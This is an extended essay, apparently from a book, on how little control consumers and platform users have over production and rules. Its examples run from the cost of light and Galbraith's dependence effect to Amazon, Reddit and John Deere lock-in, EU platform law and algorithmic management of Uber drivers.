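A German firm's customers have no seat on its supervisory board, where worker representatives can argue about what the firm should make. Customers can only choose whether to buy the product, but they have gained a great deal from factories they had no part in running.

Light is a good measure of that gain because a given amount is the same whether it comes from a campfire or a lamp. In the mid-1990s the economist William Nordhaus used a meter to record the light from 20 pounds of burning wood, and then from sesame oil in a Roman lamp. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* converts his results into working time.

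| Source of light | Modern bulb light that 60 hours' work would provide |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Carbon filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten filament bulb, 1920 | more than 5 months |
| Electric bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

The last figure is about 500,000 times the first. Official price statistics miss most of this gain. Nordhaus found in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* that traditional price indexes overstated the growth in the price of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600.

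In May 1743 the household of Edward Holyoake, the president of Harvard, spent two days making 78 pounds of tallow candles, which it used up within six months. The household had very little light, but it decided how thick to make the candles and what to put in them. A modern buyer chooses among finished bulbs after other people have decided what the bulbs contain, how long they last, who assembles them and what the power station burns.

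In 1924 the leading bulb makers formed a cartel called Phoebus, which limited the life of household bulbs to 1,000 hours and fined members whose bulbs lasted longer. The firms could defend the limit on technical grounds, because a filament that runs cooler lasts longer but gives less light for the same electricity. Buyers may have saved money overall. But they could not get a longer-lived bulb from any of these firms, and few had much reason to ask why, since light kept getting cheaper.

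### The market as a vote

Many economists think buyers still control production through what they buy. This idea is usually called consumers' sovereignty, a term that Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty* traces to a 1936 book by the economist William Harold Hutt. Hutt called consumers sovereign when they had not handed political institutions the power they exercise by buying or refusing to buy. He meant this as an ideal for judging economic systems. According to Persky's *Retrospectives* (1993), Hutt paid little attention to consumers' welfare and was mainly interested in who should hold power in a free society.

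The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises thought that consumers already controlled production through the market. In *Human Action* (Mises Institute), he compares businessmen to sailors steering a ship whose captain is the consumer. A firm that makes the wrong things loses money until somebody better takes its place. He also compares each penny spent to a ballot paper, and thought this kind of voting was fairer to minorities than an election. People who vote for a losing candidate get nothing, whereas publishers print lyric poetry as well as detective stories, and bakers make bread for people on special diets.

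Mises admitted that the rich have more votes. Suppose 100 households in a town each have £500 a month to spare and the other 900 each have £50. The 100 richer households have £50,000 of the £95,000, or 53% of the votes. If they want a golf club and everybody else wants a swimming pool, the town may well get the golf club. Mises replied that people become rich by serving consumers, so earlier votes gave them their wealth. Even if this were true of every fortune, it would only show that the rich deserve their votes, and the other 900 households could still go without a pool.

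Murray Rothbard, a free-market economist and follower of Mises, complains in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* that the idea of "consumers' sovereignty" has misled "even the best economists". He thought that people are sovereign only over themselves and their own property. A shopper can refuse to hand over her money, but the baker can equally refuse to bake. On this view, buyers have a veto over their own purchases, which is much less than control over production.

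Small groups can also vote with their money and get nothing. The economist Joel Waldfogel explained why in *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007). Suppose a radio station needs 50,000 listeners to cover its costs. A city with 60,000 jazz lovers gets a jazz station, but a city with 30,000 gets none, even if every one of them would listen all day. His research on American radio found that Black and white listeners mostly preferred different stations. Black people listened more in cities with large Black populations, where more stations catered for them, but a larger white population did not increase their listening in the same way. Mises's poetry readers do better because a small print run is cheap. The internet has helped other small groups by combining audiences from many cities.

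Buyers also cannot base their choices on working conditions they do not know about. Two shirts may look and cost the same even if one comes from a factory that locks its fire exits. Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira tested the effect of giving buyers some information by labelling coffee in 26 American grocery stores. Sales of two popular coffees were almost 10% higher when they carried a Fair Trade label instead of a meaningless one. When the stores raised the price of the cheaper labelled coffee by 9%, its sales fell by 30%, but buyers of the more expensive coffee accepted a similar rise. This suggests that some shoppers will choose products made under better working conditions if they are told about the conditions and the price is not too high.

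Even a well-informed buyer has little reason to base purchases on effects that fall mostly on other people. Suppose a device that cleans a car's exhaust costs £100 and prevents £300 worth of harm, spread evenly over a city of a million drivers. A driver who buys one pays £100 and gets back 0.03p in cleaner air. If everybody bought one, each driver would gain £300 for £100. The device would sell poorly, but the same drivers could easily vote for a law requiring it.

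### Where wants come from

Choosing what to buy gives people less control if sellers have shaped what they want. In *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1998, first published 1958) imagines a man attacked every morning by demons that give him a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. It would be kind to supply these goods, but if he had bred the demons himself, he might be better off with fewer demons than with more goods.

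The Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that in rich societies, producing more goods creates new wants, because people want what their neighbours have and because firms advertise. He called this the dependence effect, and concluded that a society with more goods isn't necessarily better off, since it may only have more wants to satisfy. He also argued that if advertising can create a want, the want cannot be very urgent, because nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

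In *The New Industrial State*, Galbraith (1967) explained why large firms would want to manage demand. A new car takes years and a lot of money to develop, so the manufacturer cannot wait to see what people want. Economists usually assumed that instructions run from the consumer to the market to the producer, which Galbraith called the "accepted sequence". In his "revised sequence", the producer designs the car, sets its price, and then persuades enough buyers to want it. General Motors made about half of American cars, so its designs "do not reflect the current mode, but are the current mode", in a line quoted in Kansas State University's *John Kenneth Galbraith*.

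Galbraith wrote that the two sequences exist side by side and that buyers can still force producers to change. Anyone determined enough can ignore advertising, but too few people will do so to upset a firm's plans. He also thought that managing demand creates a partial illusion among buyers that they are following their own wishes. If he was right, consumers are a case of masking, because the same selling that brings them more goods keeps them from noticing who decided what they would want.

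Galbraith's critics pointed to the Edsel, a car that Ford launched for the 1958 model year with enormous publicity and dropped two years later. He replied that the Edsel was famous only because such failures were so rare. This answer is weak, because the Edsel is famous for how much money Ford lost on it, and shops drop unpopular products all the time without anybody writing about them.

Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, attacked the argument itself in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that people learn nearly all their wants from others, except perhaps food, shelter and sex, but argued that learned wants can still be important. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and his own taste for Jane Austen was not "original with myself". If learned wants were unimportant, literature would be worthless, and so would schools that teach children to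 enjoy it. He also denied that any one producer can decide what consumers want, because rival producers are all trying to do the same and because consumers influence one another much more than producers influence them.

Hayek was right that a learned want can be a person's own. Someone who learns to love Austen at school can later explain why, compare her with Trollope, and change their mind. But Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if producers could determine wants. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how well advertising works.

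Profits are poor evidence of how much advertising changes what people buy. Galbraith cited a 1967 study that found higher profits in industries that advertise heavily, and later work that disputed the connection. Even if the connection is real, firms with popular products may just have more money to spend on advertising. A better method is to compare what people buy when they see more or fewer advertisements. In a 2021 paper, Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman did this for television advertising by 288 American brands of packaged goods. For the typical brand, doubling the advertising would raise sales by only about 1%, and for more than 80% of brands the last dollar spent on it lost money. Most of these brands were already familiar, and advertising may do more for a new product. Still, the results support Hayek's view of what a single producer can do.

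Galbraith also claimed that advertising as a whole makes people want more goods and keeps them working to pay for those goods. Hayek called producers' efforts "uncoordinated", but they can still all encourage people to buy more. Soap makers compete with one another, but none of them pays for advertisements suggesting that people buy less and work less.

The evidence for this wider claim is mixed. Richard Ashley, Clive Granger and Richard Schmalensee found in 1980 that American consumption helped predict later advertising, but not the other way round. This suggests that firms advertise more when people are already spending more. But Matthew Baker and Lisa George compared American households that got television early in the 1950s with those that got it later, and found that early access made households more likely to borrow to buy household goods, although it did not raise their total non-mortgage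 debt. We can't tell whether the commercials or the comfortable homes in the programmes caused this, but Galbraith's argument covers both.

John Kenneth Galbraith's account of the big car companies has held up less well. General Motors sold about half of the cars in America in the 1960s and less than a fifth by 2017, when an article on the economics blog Digitopoly (2017) called his worries about corporate power "largely wrong". His son, the economist James Galbraith, replied to such critics in The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic We Live*. He argued that Japanese carmakers did not show that markets rule, because they belonged to a rival planning system that had grown strong enough to invade America's. Both could be right, since many American drivers abandoned General Motors, but the cars they chose instead were also planned by large companies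 without their input.

### What households stopped making

Braverman argued that it had become much harder for buyers who disliked everything on the shelf to make what they wanted at home. His chapter "The Universal Market" describes how much American workers' families still made for themselves around 1890. In a study of 2,500 families in coal, iron and steel regions, about half kept animals or grew vegetables. Of 7,000 working-class families the government investigated, fewer than half bought any bread, and the average family used more than 1,000 pounds of flour a year.

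Factories then took over much of this work. Farms made almost all of America's butter in 1879 but little more than a fifth by 1939, and the share of flour used by commercial bakeries rose from a seventh to over two-fifths between 1899 and 1939. Braverman thought that firms first sold people goods they had once made themselves, then services such as care for the old, and then invented new products that became indispensable as the alternatives disappeared. He called the result an "atrophy of competence", because people found almost everything easier to buy than to do themselves.

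Buying bread can be the sensible choice for every family that does it. Suppose a homemade loaf costs 3 cents in flour and takes 20 minutes of a woman's attention, while the shop charges 6 cents. If she can earn 12 cents an hour, her 20 minutes are worth 4 cents, so the shop's loaf is a cent cheaper. But she then needs the wage to buy bread. During the Pennsylvania coal strike of 1902, hundreds of miners' families could not have held out without their small farms and gardens, according to a contemporary account that Braverman quotes. Growing food gave them some control over whether to accept an employer's terms.

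Ruth Schwartz Cowan's history of household technology, *More Work for Mother* (1983), supports part of this account. Factories did take over making cloth, soap and much of the family's food, but she found that new technology mostly removed the work of men and children. An iron stove burned less wood, so men had less to chop, but women still cooked and began to make more elaborate meals. According to the sociologist Joann Vanek, full-time housewives did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. The economist Valerie Ramey later estimated that the average for all women of working age fell by only about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965.

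"Atrophy" poorly describes what happened to these women, because they were still producing a great deal. Some work even moved back into the home. In the 1920s many families sent their washing to commercial laundries, until electric washing machines brought it back. Shops stopped delivering groceries, so customers collected them by car. Cowan also described communal kitchens, cooperative laundries and cooked-meal delivery services, most of which failed. She concluded that families generally preferred privacy and running their own homes, even when sharing would have saved work. The washing machine gave these families more control as well as more capability, since they decided when and how to wash.

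Consumers could choose among the machines on sale, but they had less influence over which machines firms developed. In the 1920s, American households could have had refrigerators that ran on gas and had no motor to hum or break down. General Electric, which also sold equipment to electricity companies, invested in electric models, as did General Motors through its Frigidaire business. Servel, the main American maker of gas refrigerators, was much smaller. Cowan argued that the electric refrigerator won because large firms spent heavily on developing and promoting it, much as the Air Force's money had helped numerical control to beat record-playback.

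### The car as a radical monopoly

A popular product can remove the alternatives even without a powerful firm behind it. The social critic Ivan Illich called this a radical monopoly, to distinguish it from an ordinary monopoly, in which one company controls a market. For example, cars of any make take over the streets and spread out the city until people can no longer get around on foot or by bicycle, and have to buy transport they once provided for themselves.

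In *Energy and Equity* (1974), Illich calculated that the typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car, looking after it and earning the money to pay for it. He travelled 7,500 miles in that time, or less than 5 miles an hour. This looks far too low. At 25 miles an hour, the driving takes 300 hours. If the car costs $1,500 a year and the man earns $4 an hour, he works another 375 hours to pay for it. That makes about 11 miles an hour, which is nearly three times walking speed but only about as fast as a bicycle. Illich also left out the benefits of carrying children and shopping and staying dry.

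Illich's point about the alternatives is stronger than his arithmetic. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. Travellers mostly drove or flew, and used the train when the weather was bad. Each decided only how to make that day's trip, and nobody asked them whether they wanted the town to have a railway. Kahn thought they might well have paid something to keep it. He called such outcomes "the tyranny of small decisions". A market can respond correctly to every purchase without ever giving consumers a choice about the larger outcome.

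### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a bad product or organisation. Exit means leaving, for example by buying from somebody else, and voice means complaining, organising or voting for a change. The consumers Mises described have only exit. They can leave quickly and without anyone's permission, but the firm may not find out why they left. Exit also works only if leaving is easy, and it is often hard to leave platforms that lock their users in.

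Hirschman noticed that exit (customers leaving) can weaken voice (customers complaining). Nigeria's railways ran badly even though they competed with lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and were most likely to complain, switched to lorries, and the government covered the railways' losses. Competition can also fail to correct a fault that every firm's product shares. If 1,000 angry customers leave firm A for firm B each year, and 1,000 leave B for A, neither firm loses sales overall, so neither has a reason to fix the fault.

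American car buyers in the early 1960s could choose between makes but had little say in how safe the cars were. Fords and Chevrolets both had rigid steering columns, which a head-on crash could drive into the driver's chest. Ford had promoted safety features such as seat belts and padded dashboards in 1956, but Chevrolet outsold it that year, and many people in the industry decided that safety did not sell. The sales figures are weak evidence of what buyers would have chosen if they had known more, because there were no published crash tests to compare cars. Still, buyers may have known the risks and preferred to spend their money on something else.

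Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked the car industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president, James Roche, apologised to a Senate subcommittee. That September President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which Congress had passed with no votes against. The act let the government set minimum safety standards for every new car and required manufacturers to tell owners about defects. New rules soon required seat belts and steering columns that collapsed in a crash.

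In 2015 the government's road safety agency estimated that safety technology in vehicles had saved more than 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012. Not all of that is due to the law, since manufacturers introduced some of the technology themselves and seat belts help only people who wear them. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the early standards had saved no lives overall, because drivers who felt safer took more risks and killed more pedestrians. Most later studies have found that drivers do this much less than he thought.

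The act gave no individual driver a say in how General Motors designed its cars, but it gave voters as a group some control over the minimum standards every manufacturer had to meet. It also took away the choice of a cheaper new car without seat belts. The government later went further, and most new cars for 1974 would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts. So many owners complained that Congress abolished the requirement in October 1974. Manufacturers could lobby too. In 1969 the government first proposed a rule that would have led to airbags, but the law did not require them in every new car until the 1998 models.

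## Platforms that give users tools and keep the rules

A platform is a service, such as a social network or an online marketplace, that lets people deal with one another and sets the rules for doing so. Users who leave a platform generally lose what they have built up there, such as followers or customer reviews. By contrast, a driver who disliked Chevrolet's steering columns could buy his next car from another company and lose nothing by having owned a Chevrolet.

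### How lock-in develops

These platforms usually start by offering a useful tool at a low price. Facebook gave people a free way to publish to everyone they knew, and Amazon let small manufacturers reach millions of shoppers without renting a shop. Early users then attract others. In its *Complaint* (2023) against Amazon, the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, describes what the company calls its "flywheel". Shoppers attract sellers, the sellers' wider range of goods attracts more shoppers, and the shoppers' reviews and data make the site more useful still.

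A user who leaves a platform after a few years has to start again without what they built up there. Lock-in means that users would lose so much by leaving that the owner can worsen the terms and still keep them. The owner can then raise fees, change which products or posts appear first, or cut off access. The writer Cory Doctorow called the resulting decline "enshittification".

Suppose a woman makes garden trowels and sells 10,000 a year on a marketplace for $20 each. Each trowel costs $8 to make, and the marketplace takes $7 for commission, advertising and delivery, which leaves her $5. If she sold from her own website, advertising and delivery would cost $5, so she would earn $7 on each. But she would lose her 3,000 reviews and her place in the marketplace's search results. The website would cost $10,000 to set up, and she expects to sell 4,000 trowels there in the first year, 6,000 in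 the second and 8,000 in the third.

| Year | Profit if she stays | Profit if she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $18,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $42,000 |
| 3 | $50,000 | $56,000 |
| Total | $150,000 | $116,000 |

Leaving would cost her $34,000 over the three years. If the marketplace raises its fee by $f$ dollars a trowel, and she expects to sell 30,000 trowels there over that time, she does better by leaving only when

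$$30{,}000 \times f > 34{,}000$$

which means a rise of more than about $1.13. The marketplace can therefore charge her an extra dollar a trowel, and she will sensibly pay it. If she could take her reviews with her and sell 7,000 trowels in the first year, 7,500 in the second and 8,000 in the third, leaving would cost her only $2,500, and she would go if the fee rose by more than about 8 cents.

She might also leave if she could plan further ahead. Over four years, with the extra dollar, she would earn $160,000 by staying and $172,000 by leaving. But she would have to live on $18,000 in the first year, and many small business owners could not.

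Lock-in does not always leave users worse off overall. The economist Paul Klemperer showed that firms that expect to lock customers in may compete for them by offering low prices at first. If the marketplace had charged the trowel maker $2 less on each of her first 30,000 trowels, she would have gained $60,000, twice what the extra dollar costs her over the next 30,000. A seller who joined after the discount ended would pay the extra dollar without having had the discount.

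People can also feel unable to leave because everybody else has stayed. In 2023, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues asked American college students how much they would want to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average, the students wanted $59 if others carried on, but they would have paid $28 for everybody at their university, including themselves, to stop. Students are unusually heavy users, so the figures may not fit other people, but they do show that someone can use a platform every day and still wish that nobody did.

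### Facebook lets its users vote

For a few years, Facebook's users had a formal say over its rules. The company promised this in 2009, after an outcry about a change to its terms. Under the system Eddy (2012) describes in *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies*, Facebook put a proposed change to a vote if it attracted more than 7,000 comments. The result was binding only if at least 30% of all users took part; otherwise, the company could treat it as advice.

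In November 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish user votes on its governance. The proposal drew more than 20,000 comments, which triggered one last vote from 3 to 10 December, according to the Daily Dot. Facebook emailed more than a billion people about it. Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote* reported a final count of 668,872 voters, of whom 589,141, or 88%, opposed the changes. A binding result needed about 300 million voters. Facebook went ahead, and its new policies also let it combine its users' data with data from Instagram.

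As Facebook grew, a binding vote required more people, but triggering a vote always took 7,000 comments. In 2009, when Facebook had about 200 million users, a binding vote needed 60 million people, and by 2012 it needed five times as many. Facebook complained that the comment rule rewarded quantity over quality. The complaint had some merit, because a few thousand people could call a vote of the whole site, but Facebook could have fixed this by raising the number of comments required.

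According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2012), a Washington Post editorial took the turnout as a sign that users did not care about privacy. Many probably didn't, but anyone who did care and could do the arithmetic would have known that the vote would fail, and so had little reason to read the documents. We can't tell from the turnout which group was larger. Facebook publicly announced that it was giving up the voting procedure, which had hardly constrained it.

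### Reddit's moderators go on strike

Reddit's users had no vote, but the site depended on some of them for unpaid work. Volunteers moderate its thousands of forums, called subreddits, by removing spam and enforcing each forum's rules. Many of these moderators preferred to use apps built by outside developers. The apps got posts through Reddit's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs request data from Reddit, and Reddit had let them use it for free.

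In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for access to its API. From 1 July the price was 24 cents per 1,000 requests, according to TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained*. Apollo, a popular app, made about 7 billion requests a month, which would have cost about $20 million a year. On 8 June its developer, Christian Selig, announced that he would have to close it, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Several other apps closed too.

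More than 7,000 subreddits went private for two days from 12 June (Larkin, 2023, *Unpacking Reddit's escalating API crisis*). Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, refused to change course. According to Fortune (2023), he told reporters that the protesting forums were "not going to stay offline indefinitely", and he was ready to find new moderators for them. The charge took effect on schedule, but Reddit exempted some non-commercial apps that blind people relied on.

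Reddit could easily replace the moderators who had stopped work, unlike General Motors during the Flint sit-down strike. It could reopen a forum from its own offices and give the moderators' powers to somebody else. The moderators had built the forums and ran them every day, but only with permissions that Reddit could take back.

Reddit had a reasonable case for charging some apps. DIGIT reported that Reddit hoped to break even that year, had laid off about 5% of its staff, and would charge only apps making more than 100 queries a minute. Those apps also let people read Reddit without seeing its advertisements. Selig calculated that the average Apollo user made 344 requests a day, which would cost about $2.50 a month. Some users would probably have paid that, but he had a month's notice and had already sold yearly subscriptions at a much lower price.

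Most Reddit users don't seem to have minded enough to leave. Reddit had about 73 million daily users at the end of 2023 and more than 100 million a year later. Most of them had never used the outside apps, so the change had little direct effect on them. In February 2024 Reddit also disclosed that it had signed contracts worth $203 million in total to license its data. Google was one of the buyers, and wanted the data partly for training AI. People had written the posts on the site for each other, and Reddit did not ask them whether it should sell the data.

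### Sellers who depend on Amazon

Amazon's many sellers depend on it for their income. Independent sellers accounted for 60% of the units sold on the site in the second quarter of 2023. That September, the FTC and 17 states sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly. They alleged that it took close to half of every dollar from the typical seller who used its warehouses and delivery service. According to a summary by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, they also alleged that fees for the service had risen by about 30% in two years.

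The FTC's allegations about how Amazon keeps its sellers from leaving matter more than the size of its cut. "Half of every dollar" overstates that cut, because the fees pay for storing, packing and delivering the goods, which a seller who left would have to pay somebody else to do.

One concerns prices. The trowel maker could leave her marketplace gradually by selling trowels for $18 on her own website while still selling them for $20 on the marketplace. Her regular customers would move over, and she would never have to live on $18,000. The FTC alleged that Amazon searches the internet for such discounts and punishes the sellers who offer them, who may lose the "Buy Box", the part of the page where shoppers click to buy, or drop far down the search results. Amazon's contracts used to forbid sellers from charging less elsewhere. Amazon removed that clause in Europe and then, in 2019, in the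 United States, but the FTC alleged that the penalties had the same effect.

Sellers who want the label for Prime, Amazon's fast-delivery subscription, have to use Amazon's warehouses, although many would rather use another company that could also fill orders from other websites. Amazon once relaxed this rule. In a less redacted copy of the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), filed that November, an executive describes an "oh crap" moment when he realised that sellers could now run their own warehouses and supply rival marketplaces from them. Amazon brought the rule back. The FTC chose which messages to quote, but the executive's worry seems to have been competition rather than slow deliveries.

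Amazon has replied that any shop would avoid promoting a bad deal, that sellers choose whether to use its services, and that the FTC's demands would raise prices and slow deliveries. If a trowel is cheaper elsewhere, hiding Amazon's higher-priced offer helps the shopper looking at it. But if the seller responds by raising the price on her own site, shoppers pay more everywhere. Which happens more often is a factual question for the courts.

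California has a similar case against Amazon. In February 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited evidence suggesting that Amazon had conspired with suppliers to raise their prices on other websites, according to ILSR (2026), a group that campaigns against corporate monopolies. The California case is due to go to trial in January 2027 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon*, 2026). The judge in the FTC's case set its trial for 29 March 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025).

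### The tractor that only a dealer could fix

A farmer who pays several hundred thousand dollars for a John Deere combine harvester owns it, but Deere can still decide who repairs it. Small computers now run many of the machine's functions, so a mechanic often needs software to diagnose a fault or make the machine accept a new part. In their *Amended Complaint* (2025), the FTC and five states alleged that Deere gave the full version of this software only to its authorised dealers and offered farmers and independent mechanics a weaker one. Deere acknowledged in a court filing (John Deere, 2025) that it had developed both programs and supplied one to its dealers, but it called the lawsuit baseless.

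Deere has said that fewer than 2% of repairs need reprogramming, and that only about 25 of the more than 5,000 parts in its latest combine do. The FTC replied that farmers can't tell beforehand which repairs these will be. If two of a farm's 100 breakdowns need the dealer's software and another 18 produce a warning that the farmer can't interpret, she may call the dealer for all 20, especially at harvest time, when a wasted day can spoil a crop. Deere's figure could be correct and still greatly understate how much repair work went to its dealers.

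Deere also profits from parts, and dealers almost always install Deere's own. The FTC quoted a Deere employee who expected the weaker program to be too expensive for nearly all customers, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available". The employee added that, in Deere's experience, offering it greatly reduced customers' complaints about being captive. This comes close to deliberate masking, because a small gain in what farmers could do would help quiet their objections to what they still couldn't do. The evidence is one person's message, though, and the farmers weren't fooled for long. They lobbied for repair laws in states across the country and won one in Colorado.

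In 2025 Deere released a better program, PRO Service, at $195 per tractor, according to AgWeb's *Right To Repair Granted?*. Deere's own list in *Access all the tools you need* shows that in June 2026 the program still could not perform some engine tests or reprogram certain forage harvesters. By then Deere had agreed to pay $99 million to settle a separate lawsuit by farmers, without admitting wrongdoing. Tsai's *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026) quotes a report that the settlement would repay farmers 26% to 53% of what they had been overcharged, compared with 5% to 15% in a typical case.

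Deere settled with the FTC and the states on 8 July 2026. According to the FTC's *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2026), Deere must give farmers and independent mechanics the same repair tools as its dealers by 31 December 2026, on "fair and reasonable" terms that take account of what they can afford. They will be able to clear fault codes, pair new electronic parts and restart a machine after an emissions shutdown, among other tasks, according to *Attorney General Ellison scores win for farmers’ right to repair* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Dealers may not retaliate against farmers who do their own repairs. The terms last ten years, subject to a judge's approval, which the parties were still seeking when the Associated Press reported the deal in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026).

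Deere still keeps some control. It has to share a new tool only once more than half of its dealers have it, so those dealers get it first. It also still writes the software, and a tractor can outlast the agreement by a decade. Farmers have also been slow to use the tools they already have. According to a Wired report that Tsai quotes, PRO Service had about a thousand users a day after its first year, and Deere has at least 1.8 million machines in the United States. A tractor doesn't need the software every day, but if each machine needed it one day a year, there would be about 4,900 users a day.

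### The case for leaving the rules with the owner

Many of the people who depend on platforms had much less before. The trowel maker might have sold 1,000 trowels a year at craft fairs, and even after the fee rise she earns far more than she did then. She had no earlier say over a marketplace with millions of shoppers, because none existed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure this kind of gain by offering people money to give up Facebook for a month. In 2016 the median user wanted about $48 to give up the free service. As the students in Bursztyn's study showed, part of that sum may reflect the fear of missing out on what others are doing, but probably not all of it.

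Platforms also need someone to stop cheating. Amazon reported blocking more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. If sellers voted on its review rules, the people behind the fake reviews would get a vote too. A platform may also have to change such rules at short notice and keep its detection methods secret, since people who know exactly what triggers a block can avoid it. That is a good reason for owners to set some rules without consulting anyone. It doesn't justify penalising a seller for charging less on her own website, because doing so cheats nobody.

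Competition sometimes protects users as well. In August 2010 Digg, then a popular site for sharing links, introduced a redesign that its users hated. Many of them moved to Reddit, a similar site that soon overtook it. Amazon also seems to respond to rivals. When the cheap clothing retailer Shein was growing quickly, Amazon cut its commission on clothes priced below $15 from 17% to 5%, starting in January 2024.

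Digg's users could leave because a good alternative already existed and because they had little to leave behind. A list of old links is worth much less to its owner than 3,000 reviews. Competition also helps newcomers more than people already locked in, because a new seller can compare marketplaces before she has built up anything on them. This doesn't hold when the platform gives everybody the same terms, as Amazon did with its commission on clothes.

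### What the European Union's rules gave back

The European Union has gone further than the United States in limiting what platform owners can do. Under the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must explain why and let the user appeal. The European Commission counted about 165 million appeals to platforms in the first two years, and the platforms reversed about 30% of the decisions, or nearly 50 million.

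Before the act, many users would have had no explanation and nobody to appeal to. But the figures are also consistent with platforms making huge numbers of careless decisions and leaving users to catch the mistakes. Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent body, although its decisions don't bind the platform. In the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People who take a case that far probably have stronger complaints than most, so we can't conclude that half of all removals are wrong.

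The act also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to stop switching Dutch users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen the alternative. Two months later the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the act, partly because X sold the blue tick that had once marked verified accounts.

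Users still have no say in the rules. A platform has to tell them about significant changes to its terms but doesn't have to ask them. Facebook's users once had a right to vote on such changes, but it hardly ever mattered. European users now have a right to complain, and their complaints have changed millions of individual decisions, but they cannot change the rules.

The Digital Markets Act deals with lock-in more directly. Since March 2024 it has applied to "gatekeepers", very large companies including Amazon, Apple, Google's owner Alphabet and Meta. They must let users move their data elsewhere, and they may not stop sellers from charging less on other websites, a practice the FTC accuses Amazon of in America. Amazon had already promised the Commission in 2022 that European sellers could qualify for Prime and choose their own delivery companies. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple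 €500 million for preventing app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store, and Meta €200 million over how it obtained consent to combine people's data.

The effects on users so far are modest. Apple now has to show European iPhone owners a list of web browsers to choose from, and Mozilla reported that daily use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France, though from a low base. WhatsApp has to let its users exchange messages with people on other services, which could do more than anything else in the act to make leaving easier, because users could switch apps without losing touch with their friends. The first connections, which Meta announced in November 2025, were with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, where few people had friends to write to.

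These rules also have drawbacks. In 2024 Apple held back several new features from European customers, including one for controlling an iPhone from a Mac, and blamed the act's requirement to make its products work with those of its rivals. Apple has an interest in making the act unpopular, and could perhaps have complied sooner. Even so, these customers had to wait for features that some of them wanted, while the act gave them a choice of browsers and app stores that many had never asked for.

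## Flexible hours under algorithmic management

For drivers and couriers who find work through an app, the platform's rules determine which jobs they get, what each job pays and whether they can keep working. Researchers call this algorithmic management, in which software assigns, prices or rates work, or disciplines workers, as a human manager once did. About 43 million people in the European Union work through such apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

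The apps have made this work much easier to take up. A London black-cab driver typically spends three or four years memorising the city's streets for an exam called the Knowledge. An Uber driver needs a licence too, but the app finds the passengers, gives directions and collects the fares. Drivers also choose their own hours, so they can stop at three to fetch a child from school and start again at nine without asking anybody. Frederick Taylor, by contrast, prescribed how people worked as well as what they did (Qin and Cheon, 2026, *Labor, Capital, and Machine*).

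### One job offer

Suppose an Uber driver in London logs in one evening and her phone offers her £12 for a 25-minute trip, with an 8-minute drive to the pickup. She has a few seconds to decide. The software has already chosen her over other nearby drivers and set the passenger's fare at, say, £20. She can't see that fare, and Uber forbids her to ask the passenger about it, according to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study of British Uber drivers.

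She may refuse, but Uber doesn't pay her for the time she then spends waiting. If waiting is the only cost of refusing, she should accept when

$$p \geq r \times t$$

where $p$ is the pay for the job, $t$ is the time it takes in hours, including the drive to the pickup, and $r$ is what she usually earns per hour, counting the time she spends waiting. This job takes 33 minutes, or 0.55 hours. The drivers in the Oxford study averaged £22.20 an hour in the year before Uber changed its pricing in 2023, and £19.06 in the year after. At the first rate she needs at least £12.21, so she turns the job down. At the second she needs only £10.48, so she takes it. As waiting times grow, drivers have good reason to accept jobs they would once have refused, without anybody ordering them to.

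Drivers who refuse jobs may also be penalised in other ways. According to the UK Supreme Court's 2021 judgment on Uber drivers, the company warned drivers who declined too many trips, then logged them off for ten minutes if they didn't improve. Some drivers who spoke to the Oxford researchers suspected that the software still sent them fewer jobs after a refusal. "Oh I'd better accept whether it suits me or not", one of them said. The study doesn't show whether they were right, but the suspicion is enough to change what people do. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch report that drivers in a dozen countries had accepted rides they thought unsafe because they feared for their ratings.

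### What flexible hours are worth

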